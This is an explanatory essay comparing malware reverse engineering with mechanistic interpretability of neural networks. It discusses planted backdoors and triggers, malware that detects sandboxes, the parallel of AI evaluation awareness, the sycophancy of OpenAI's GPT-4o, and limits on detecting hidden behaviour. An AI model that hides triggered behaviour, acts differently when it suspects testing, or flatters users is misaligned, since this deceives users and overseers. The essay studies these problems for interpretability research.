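# Software Reverse Engineering and Malware Analysis as a Model for AI Interpretability

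## Compiled programs, trained networks and how each is studied

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a computer program does, and how, without the source code its programmers wrote. Malware analysts do this for malware, which is software written to do harm and usually disguised or made hard to analyse. Interpretability researchers similarly try to find out what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots and image recognisers. They have mostly looked to biology and neuroscience as models for their work, but some of them think reverse engineering is the better comparison. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of both compiled programs and neural networks.

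### From source code to binary and back

Source code is a program as people write it, with names, types and comments. The function below, in the programming language C, calculates a delivery charge.

```
// 1 per small box, 2 per large box, plus a fixed 3
long charge(long small, long large) {
    return small + 2 * large + 3;
}
```

The text after the two slashes is a comment, which has no effect on the program. The word `long` is a type that marks each value as a whole number of a certain size. For four small boxes and five large ones, the function returns 4 + 10 + 3, or 17.

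A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions and data that the processor uses. Harvey Mudd College's *Lesson 5*, a teaching page on machine code, shows the six bytes compiled from a function that does the same arithmetic but uses different names. The bytes are on the left, in base-16 notation, with a readable version on the right.

```
48 8d 44 77 03    leaq 0x3(%rdi,%rsi,2), %rax
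c3                retq
```

Disassembly is the step from the left column to the right one. The names with percent signs are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. By convention, the first input arrives in `%rdi`, the second in `%rsi`, and the result is returned in `%rax`. The long instruction adds the first input, twice the second, and 3, then puts the total in `%rax`. `retq` returns control to the caller. Even single bytes have identifiable roles. The 03 is the fixed charge, and the 77 encodes the two input registers and the factor of 2.

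The "lea" in `leaq` stands for "load effective address", because the instruction was designed to calculate positions in memory. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) explains that compilers also use it for ordinary sums because it can add two registers and put the answer in a third in a single step. A reader with only the six bytes therefore cannot tell whether the result is an amount of money or a location in memory. Compilation also removes the comment and the names of the inputs. The function's name sometimes survives in a separate symbol table, if the program's publisher has not removed it.

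Decompilation goes further than disassembly and rebuilds something like source code. For these six bytes a decompiler would print roughly this:

```
long FUN_0040288e(long param_1, long param_2) {
    return param_1 + param_2 * 2 + 3;
}
```

The names are placeholders. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known security flaws in binaries, gives names of this kind as typical. The arithmetic is right, but the output has no mention of boxes or delivery.

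Longer functions lose more information when they are compiled and then decompiled. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) shows a short library function beside its decompiled version. One line of the original stores the end of a memory buffer in a field named `end`. The decompiled line writes `a3 + a2` to the address `a1 + 8`, which identifies the field only by its distance of eight bytes from the start of the record. The decompiler also mistakenly added a return value that the original function does not have.

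*The Impact of Obfuscations on ML-Based Decompilation Improvement* (2025) describes source code as having a formal part for the machine and a natural-language part for people, and says that compilers discard the second. The compiled program keeps what the processor needs: the arithmetic, the constants, the points where the program branches between two paths, and the sizes and positions of data.

An analyst also generally cannot tell from a compiled program how its author chose to express a computation. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt (2025) compiled four routines for adding two numbers, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, and the compiler reduced all four to the same single instruction. Similar source code can also compile to very different instructions. In *Compiler Optimization in a Language you Can Understand* (2024), a function that doubles a number takes two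 instructions with optimisation, while a near-identical one takes nine without it.

Because different source programs can compile to the same binary, decompilers generally don't aim to recover the exact original. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on source code recovery, describes the practical goal as readable code that is functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that it gives the same output for every input. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which collected 405 studies, similarly describes a decompiler as reconstructing a higher-level account of the program from the information left in the binary.

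### A small network layer

A neural network is mostly a large collection of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), perhaps the most common choice according to Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. With ReLU, the layer computes ReLU(W**x** + **b**), where **x** is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and **b** the list of biases.

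Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives the same order as before, four small boxes and five large ones, so that **x** = (4, 5).

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3 | 1×4 + 2×5 + 3 = 17 | 17 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0 | 1×4 − 1×5 + 0 = −1 | 0 |

The results in the last column are activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. (Below, "weights" loosely includes biases, as it often does.) Neuron A computes the delivery charge. It gives the same result as the compiled function for any real order, and its three numbers, like the six bytes, do not show what they are for.

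Without ReLU, there would be little point in having more than one layer, as the algebra in course slides from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI, 2018) shows. Feeding one purely linear layer into another gives W₂(W₁**x** + **b**₁) + **b**₂, which multiplies out to (W₂W₁)**x** + (W₂**b**₁ + **b**₂), a single linear layer with different numbers. ReLU prevents this collapse by replacing negative values with zero. It also works partly like an "if" in a program. For example, neuron B's activation is zero unless the order has more small boxes than large ones, in which case it is the difference between the two counts.

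"More small boxes than large" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a network represents. Here a single neuron represents the feature, but more generally a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah offers a definition along these lines but finds it unsatisfactory because it excludes any feature that people don't understand. His talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a clear example from a real network, a neuron in an image recogniser that responds to cars and whose weights connect it to earlier neurons for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is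 superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another.

Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which calculates how the error on an example would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the correct charge for the order above was 20. Neuron A gave 17, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error is −24 for the first weight, −30 for the second and −6 for the bias. Moving each number by a hundredth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, changes the weights from 1 and 2 to 1.24 and 2.30, and the bias from 3 to 3.06. The neuron now gives 19.52. Training a real network usually starts from random weights and repeats such steps over enormous numbers of examples.

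No one chooses the value of an individual weight, such as 1.24. People write the training program and choose the number of layers and the measure of error. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, the designer only has to find the right "general function family", and training determines which function in that family the network computes. Ordinary software starts as a plan, which is written as source code and then turned into a binary, whereas training produces a network's weights directly from a goal. As Olah puts it, "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

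This makes "decompilation" a slightly misleading word for rebuilding a readable program from a network's weights, though researchers use it. Dramko and colleagues could grade a decompiler by comparing its output with the programmer's source code. A researcher who extracts a program from a network has no original source code to compare it with, and has to check the program against the network's behaviour and its internal numbers. As a partial remedy, researchers train models to have a known hidden behaviour, here called planted-behaviour models, and test whether a detection method finds that behaviour.

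### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means studying a program or network without running it, and dynamic analysis means running it on chosen inputs and watching what happens. Stanford University's *Lab 5* makes the same distinction when it calls disassembly taken from a file a dead listing, as opposed to "live" assembly as it executes.

An analyst who reads the `leaq` instruction in the delivery function knows the result for every possible order. An analyst who only runs the function might try (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), get 3, 4 and 5, and guess the same formula. That guess assumes the function behaves the same way for all other inputs. Suppose the programmer had added a rule that an order of exactly 7,777 small boxes costs nothing. This would be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Two 64-bit inputs allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible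 orders, so nobody will find the rule by trying them all. In the disassembly, the rule would appear as a comparison with 7,777 and a jump.

For a network, static analysis means working from the weights alone. This is easy in the toy layer, where the weights 1 and −1 show that neuron B compares its two inputs, but only because we already know that the inputs are counts of boxes. Deep inside a real network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, and a weight between two neurons means little until someone has worked out what both represent. Training can also spread a backdoor over many weights.

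Dynamic analysis of a network, on the other hand, is unusually convenient. Researchers can feed it any text or image, record every activation, and change activations mid-run to see the effect. If they force neuron B to zero on an order where it would have been active, and the network's answer changes, later layers were using its output. Analysts of ordinary programs do something similar with a debugger, which pauses a program and lets them inspect or alter its memory.

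Malware authors try to defeat analysis that relies on watching a program run. MITRE D3FEND's *Dynamic Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, warns that malware may check whether it is running on a simulated machine or under a debugger and change its behaviour if so. It may also wait for a certain date or an outside command, in which case a short test will miss the malicious behaviour. The corresponding problem for AI models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

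### What malware analysts have to decide

Analysts usually take a suspect file apart because their employer wants to know whether it is harmful, what it has done to the machines it reached, how to find it on others and how to remove it. *What Is Cybersecurity Sandboxing?*, from the training company CyberDefenders, describes an analyst who receives an email attachment that looks like an invoice and has passed the employer's scanner. Opening it on an office computer would be reckless, so the analyst opens it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running and observing suspect programs. Within minutes the sandbox records activity that inspecting the file on disk had not revealed: the document started a command tool, contacted an outside address, saved a second program to disk and changed a setting so that the program would start again later.

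The scanner in this story probably relied at least partly on signatures. A signature is a known pattern, such as a particular run of bytes, that marks a file as a known kind of threat. According to the glossary entry *signature* from NIST, the US standards institute, malware signatures identify known specimens and some new variants of them. Matching known patterns is quick and takes little computation, but it is of little use against really new malware. Signatures might also be possible for AI models, such as a pattern of activations that recurs in models with a certain kind of backdoor.

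By the end of the episode, the analyst can block the outside address and search every other computer for the changed setting, but may not have read most of the second program yet.

### Two claims about interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch closest to reverse engineering, tries to explain behaviour in terms of weights, activations and features. It is easy to compare this work with the life sciences, because networks grow out of training much as organisms grow, and recording activations resembles recording from brain cells. The word "neural" is another reason for the comparison, though Jurafsky and Martin (2020) point out in *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* that it goes back to a 1943 model of the brain cell, which modern language processing no longer draws on. Even Olah, who compares weights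 to a binary and activations to a program's memory, uses biology to argue that a hard subject need not be hopeless, since nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology that cells are beyond understanding.

The case for reverse engineering as the better model includes two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false. The claim about method is that reverse engineering is the better guide to what to look at first, when to read a system and when to run it, which tools to build, and how to check a guess. This claim depends heavily on how closely weights resemble compiled code. If reverse engineers rely on traces that human programmers' habits leave in every binary, much of their method may not carry over to trained networks.

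The assurance claim is that reverse engineers regularly reach conclusions firm enough to act on without understanding the whole program, and that people who study AI systems could do the same. This would give them practical assurance, meaning enough justified confidence for a particular decision, without full understanding or proof. The analyst with the false invoice had that assurance, but needed to find only one harmful act to judge the file malicious. Whoever decides whether to release an AI model often needs the opposite finding, that no untried trigger would cause harmful behaviour.

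## The argument for treating weights like a binary, and the objections

Chris Olah's research group compared neural networks to living things before it compared them to binaries. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called their approach a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". They traced connections between individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image recogniser. Their unit of study was the circuit, a group of features and the weights that connect them.

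Olah was already trying out the programming comparison in the slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. The slides list the variables of an imaginary program, such as `is_curve`, `is_wheel` and `is_car`, each with the value `???`. In this comparison, reverse engineering a network would mean working out what every neuron stands for and then reading the weights between neurons.

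Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in the opening of *Visualizing Weights* that understanding a neural network is a little like reverse engineering a large binary, with the weights as the machine instructions. They also compared it to neuroscience, where data are much harder to get. Even a complete map of which brain cells connect would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, whereas researchers can read both directly from an artificial network's weights. Yet hardly anyone was studying weights beyond the first layer, perhaps partly because it is hard to tell what deeper neurons represent. Voss and colleagues therefore labeled each neuron in their diagrams with a generated image that activates it strongly, which they likened to a reverse engineer naming the values in a program's registers.

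They also found a case in which reading the weights gives the wrong answer. To see how one neuron affects another two layers later, they multiplied the weights along each path between them and added the products, ignoring the non-linear step. Suppose a signal *x*, which can be positive or negative, reaches one neuron with weight 1 and another with weight −1, and a later neuron adds their outputs. The products sum to 1 − 1 = 0, as if *x* had no effect. But with ReLU, the later neuron computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which is the absolute value of *x*. Something like this happens in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction.

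### From too many inputs to meaningful variables

Olah's 2022 essay on variables took the binary comparison much further, and set out these parallels:

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
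| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The architecture is the arrangement of layers, which people design. On this view it acts as an exotic kind of computer, and the weights are a program that runs on it.

The essay's main argument starts from the fact that an image recogniser, like the delivery function, has too many possible inputs for a complete survey. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and every extra pixel doubles the total. Limiting the survey to realistic pictures, an approach Olah was once quite invested in, still leaves a vast number of variations, because almost any object could enter almost any scene from any side. Researchers can study tiny networks with few inputs, or a large network's behaviour close to one particular input, but they learn little about what the large network does elsewhere.

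This much seems right, and ordinary testing has missed real failures. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes one in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain. Still, many decisions don't require checking every input. Someone who wants to know how often a model misreads ordinary photographs can test a sample of them. The argument matters most when a single rare input could do serious harm.

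Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to survey, but people still reverse engineer them. Olah argues that this is possible because code describes a program's behaviour on every input without listing the inputs, as the `leaq` instruction does for every possible delivery order. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are very large too, and people often manage to understand them eventually.

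The operating system is a weaker precedent than it looks, because programmers wrote it piece by piece and the reverse engineer knows that a readable version once existed. A trained network never had source code, and its weights could be a giant collection of special cases with nothing simpler underneath. The precedent shows only that size alone need not prevent understanding. The argument also needs the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

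The rest of Olah's argument is about variables. The line `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who has no idea what *x* and *y* are. Reverse engineers don't have variable names, and sometimes they have to work out where in memory one variable stops and the next begins. Researchers face the same problem with activations, which they must divide into parts they can understand separately. (Olah makes an exception for some very simple networks, whose operations one can describe entirely in terms of inputs and outputs.) Olah concludes that finding understandable features is arguably the central task of the field, and even puts it ahead of finding modules, because a program whose memory had no coherent variables "seems terrifying", while one written as a single giant function would only be difficult to follow.

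Olah also draws on computing to explain why he expects networks to have such variables. Processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related bits together. Similarly, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which should make training more likely to align features with single neurons. This is only a tendency, however. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons make the analyst's work harder, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 connections. Only experiments can show how far real networks have meaningful variables.

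### What a reverse engineer actually looks for

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely try to turn a whole program back into source code, as Nanda had pictured, and that doing so would be "a massive waste of time". Programs often run to hundreds of megabytes, so the main skill is finding the small part that matters while translating as few instructions as possible. Beginners get lost in the details, while experts run the program on many inputs, form a guess about how it works, and look for the few pieces of evidence that would distinguish that guess from the alternatives.

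Suppose an analyst wants to find the code that decompresses images. Decompression needs a lot of floating-point multiplication (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts), which is unusual elsewhere in a program and easy to spot in the disassembly. If the code that handles incoming images calls a block full of these multiplications, that block is very probably the decompressor, though the call alone would be weak evidence. Or suppose the analyst wants to find the code that checks a serial number, and knows that a wrong number brings up an error box. Windows programs can open such a box with a standard function called `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a debugger to pause at every call to that function, types a wrong number, and sees which call triggers the pause and what led to it.

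Nanda suggests a similar routine for networks. Researchers would train a small network to show the behaviour of interest, work out how it does so, extract a characteristic pattern, and then scan a large network for that pattern. The pattern would serve as a signature, though Nanda accepts in his notes that a match would be non-rigorous evidence.

Some of Yona's shortcuts rely on things that networks lack. One is to ask how a sensible programmer would have written the feature, but nobody wrote the weights. Another relies on the standard ways software stores images, text and other inputs. Nanda calls this a "big disanalogy", because just finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work. The notes are also one expert's account, recorded by a researcher who admits to having already thought about interpretability this way, so studies of analysts at work provide a better test.

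A reverse engineer with about seven years in computer security replied that Yona's account leaves out the tools. Before an analyst reads anything, a program such as IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja processes the whole binary, which can take hours if the file is large. It disassembles the instructions, maps which blocks of code can follow which, tracks how data moves between them, infers types, and produces something that looks like C. People spent decades developing these methods, and the commenter thinks interpretability has more to learn from them than from the habits of human analysts. A tool might recognise that a complicated set of instructions just copies a piece of text, and replace it with a single labelled step. Researchers could look for recurring patterns in networks and label them in the same way. This would probably be harder than in a binary, because compilers often keep a routine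 in one place and call it from wherever it is needed, and there is no obvious reason why training would organise a network like that.

The reply changes what Yona's point implies for practical assurance. An analyst may read only one percent of a program, but software has already translated nearly all of it into the form the analyst reads, and the analyst can open any other part on demand. Partial reading works partly because of this translation. A table of weights is complete and exact, but it is closer to the raw bytes than to this translation.

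### The case for natural science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science". Its objects are mathematical and artificial, and researchers can inspect and change every part of them. Yet researchers can't deduce what they want to know from the weights, because the variables that explain a network's behaviour are generally not its individual neurons or weights. Like other scientists, they have to observe, guess and try to refute their guesses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that scientists posit to explain what they see. If they are right, identifying a feature is more like forming a new scientific concept than recovering a name that a compiler deleted.

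Kästner and Crook argue more directly that people should investigate complex AI systems as they would organisms, rather than as technical artefacts. They recommend strategies from the life sciences: breaking a behaviour into simpler functions, locating each in some part of the system, interfering with that part to see what changes, and putting the pieces back together. Their main example is the group of curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe the algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full curves. To check this description, the researchers showed the neurons artificial curves and found that neither colour nor fill made much difference. One of them also set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded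 much like the original.

Olah and colleagues call this last test a "cleanroom reimplementation", a software term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does without copying the original code. So the best example for the biological comparison includes a technique from reverse engineering. Kästner and Crook also rely on ways in which networks are more like software than like brains when they answer the worry that biologists don't understand brains either. They are optimistic because people know a network's architecture, training data and weights, can perform any experiment on it, and can choose to build models that are easier to study.

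The two comparisons suggest similar methods. Yona described reverse engineering as using the scientific method, and a biologist would recognise the advice to form a guess and test it. The comparisons differ more in what they lead a researcher to expect. A researcher who compares a model to a binary expects a compact program with separate variables, while one who compares it to an organism expects many interacting parts and won't be surprised if no neat program turns up.

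Neither comparison removes a limitation that Olah and colleagues acknowledge in their evidence. They list seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, but say that these do not fully exclude some rare second case in which the neurons respond to something else. The evidence may be good enough for a scientific claim about what a neuron usually does but not for ruling out a backdoor, which is such a rare second case.

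### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip exactly and record every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against that knowledge.

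Neuroscientists often learn about brain areas from the effects of damage to them. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor belongs to a simple component, such as a circuit for adding, that a particular game may or may not need while it starts.

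Recordings of activity were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording give as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical technique that reduced all the activity to six patterns did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but they showed little about how the chip processes information. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas described an "incredibly vast" gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how it helps to compute.

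The result is a useful warning for interpretability researchers, who also have complete access and unlimited data, and also switch off parts to see what breaks. It doesn't show that reverse engineers would have done better, since nobody gave them the same task under the same conditions. In Olah's table of parallels, the processor corresponds to the network's architecture, which researchers already understand. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program in memory, which Jonas and Kording didn't examine. They write that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code was running.

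They also say that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have searched for one. This agrees with Yona's advice to start from a strong guess, and is probably the experiment's best support for the claim about method. But it also requires knowing what parts to expect, and for most of what a large network does, nobody knows what the equivalent of an adder would be.

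One could reply that the chip was an unfair test. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, which evolved and have far more varied parts. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a chip's. If it has none, a method's failure to find the chip's hierarchy may not matter much for neuroscience, and the same could be true of networks. Kästner and Crook could also reply that they recommend combining methods to investigate one hypothesis, as the curve researchers did, whereas Jonas and Kording mostly tried standard methods one after another.

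### How much explanation people can use

Some critics think the whole project of mechanistic interpretability is misguided, whatever field it borrows from. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, non-linear connections produce behaviour that is hard to trace to any one part. Weather is a similar system, and meteorologists don't predict it by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, because a model that could be described so briefly could probably have been far smaller.

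Olah warns readers not to expect a short explanation, and predicts that the work will be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The critics' point about exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps a model's general patterns but loses its unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Disassembly would still contain the rule about 7,777 small boxes, but a description of a network's main features might omit the equivalent rule.

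Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record up to May 2025. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, found components that seemed responsible for a task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating activations into features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They disagree with researchers who start from single neurons and weights, but less with reverse engineers, since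 Yona's experts also work from the top down.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This seems only half right, because people built the training process but not the algorithm it produced. Potts also concedes that in August 2025 the field still had no clear success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. There is no public evidence that analysing its internals helped.

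David Krueger objects that success at reverse engineering would make it unnecessary. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares two ways of getting a safe vehicle: repairing a broken car, or tinkering with a healthy elephant until it behaves predictably. The car stands for a system that people design from parts they understand, and the elephant for a trained network. Krueger argues that if intelligence rests on simple principles that people could recognise inside a network, they might as well build with those principles directly, and if it doesn't, reverse engineering won't find them. In a follow-up post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, he suspects that both routes lead to the same difficulty. A comment on that post identifies the difficulty as people's limited ability to understand a complete explanation of such a complex system, however they arrive at one.

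Several researchers replied to Krueger. John Wentworth said that people study the elephant because they lack the principles needed to build an engine at all, and that nobody has a broken car to repair. Nanda thought that researchers might well recognise the parts of a working system without being able to build one. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the internals of models at Redwood Research, questioned whether anyone needs the complete explanation. He argued that researchers can get some evidence on whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger thought that they probably do need to know that.

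Koen Holtman supported Krueger's position by comparing a trained network to a program written by an amateur who kept adjusting it until it passed every test. Engineers who have to prove that software is safe gave up long ago on doing so for code of that kind, and instead design for safety from the start. AI developers could in principle do the same, unlike malware analysts, who have to study whatever program the attacker wrote. However, nobody in that discussion knew how to build a system by hand that could do what GPT-3 did.

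Small weights are another reason for modest ambitions. Researchers who trace circuits usually follow the strongest connections, and Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the many weak ones. One alignment researcher argues that networks "leak", meaning that many weak connections together contribute a good deal to performance. Someone who knew how an image recogniser tells cats from dogs might try to swap the two inside the network, but the swap would work only erratically because some of the information travels by other routes. On this view, people can hope to catch the largest and most obvious problems, but can't promise anything about the rest. The researcher would therefore have developers make a general argument for a system's safety before training it, and use interpretability to check particular points in that argument.

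Kästner and Crook offer a partial reply: an explanation can be useful without covering individual parameters. How much detail it needs depends on the decision it informs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about its behaviour require much more precision. In the discussion of Krueger's post, one commenter suggested that interpretability could at least put bounds on what an AI system will do, without explaining everything. Scott Emmons asked how anyone could know that the unexplained part wouldn't break the guarantee. Nobody in the thread answered that question, though Nanda answered a related point about using weaker AI systems to help with the explaining.

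## Mathematical limits on analysing programs and networks

Emmons asked how anyone could be sure about the part of a system that nobody has explained. An automatic checker could settle this if it took any program or network and correctly reported whether it could ever do a particular harmful thing. Mathematicians proved long ago that no such checker can exist for programs. One can exist for a single run of a neural network, but it may need far more time than anyone has.

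### Why no checker works on every program

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

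For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program returns the right delivery charge for every order. Given an unrelated program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, returns `small + 2 * large + 3`. The new program is correct if P stops and never returns anything if P runs forever, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Questions about the code's appearance, however, can be answered by searching the file, for instance to see whether it contains the byte 03, which is why signatures can work.

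Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first research on computer viruses, made a similar argument about malware. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The argument appears in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and takes four steps:

1. Suppose a detector D always says correctly whether a program is a virus.
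2. Write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is a virus, so D was wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist. Cohen applied the same argument to functional equivalence. Two versions of a virus each run a supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If it returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it returns "different", neither prints anything. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no tool can always tell whether a decompiled program behaves the same as the original binary.

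These proofs rule out only a detector that is right about every program. The program that defeats such a detector is an unusual one that carries an infection routine, runs the detector on itself, and infects other files only if the detector reports it as harmless. A sensible analyst would block that file whether or not "virus" was strictly the correct label. Cohen accepted that a useful detector might flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses. A checker can also return "don't know", or accept only programs written in a restricted style.

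Cohen was slightly too optimistic in thinking that, for any particular virus, some scheme could detect it. One of his example viruses marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, so a scanner can look for that number until the attacker changes it to 123456. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses Cohen's theorem alongside one on undetectable viruses that David Chess and Steve White published in 2000. Chess and White described a virus that changes its form as it spreads. For any proposed detector, one possible form of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector reports, so even a detector built for this one virus must make mistakes.

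### Why no disguise works on every program

Another theorem limits how well people can disguise programs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved that no tool can be an ideal obfuscator for every program. An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program without changing what it computes, and someone who held the scrambled code would learn nothing beyond what they could learn by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs.

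Their proof uses two programs that share two long random numbers, *a* and *b*. The first returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Someone who can only try inputs will practically never guess *a*, so the first program looks as if it always returns 0. But someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second program and get 1. (Barak and colleagues then combine the two into a single program.)

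The theorem is little comfort to a malware analyst, because it shows only that some contrived programs must leak a secret and leaves open how well a disguise can hide anything else. Cryptographers have since found ways to achieve a weaker guarantee, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Simple secrets are even easier to hide. The programmer who made an order of 7,777 small boxes free could store a cryptographic fingerprint of that number instead of the number itself. If the secret were long enough, an analyst would see that some order is free but could not work out which. Knowing that some order is free would be enough for many decisions, and analysts have practical ways of coping with disguised code that don't depend on a theorem.

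### For a network, the obstacle is cost

Rice's theorem relies on the possibility that a program runs forever. A single pass through a fixed network always finishes, because it carries out the same number of multiplications and additions for every input. In principle, a checker could try every input. It could also use the fact that each ReLU either passes its value on or returns zero, so a network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns of "on" and "off". Within each pattern the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether a forbidden output is possible. Such a checker would always finish with the right answer, but for 300 ReLUs it might have to go through 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

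Cleverer methods can skip most of the patterns for some networks, but probably not for all. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This puts it among a large group of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and for which most computer scientists believe there is none. (That belief is the conjecture P ≠ NP.)

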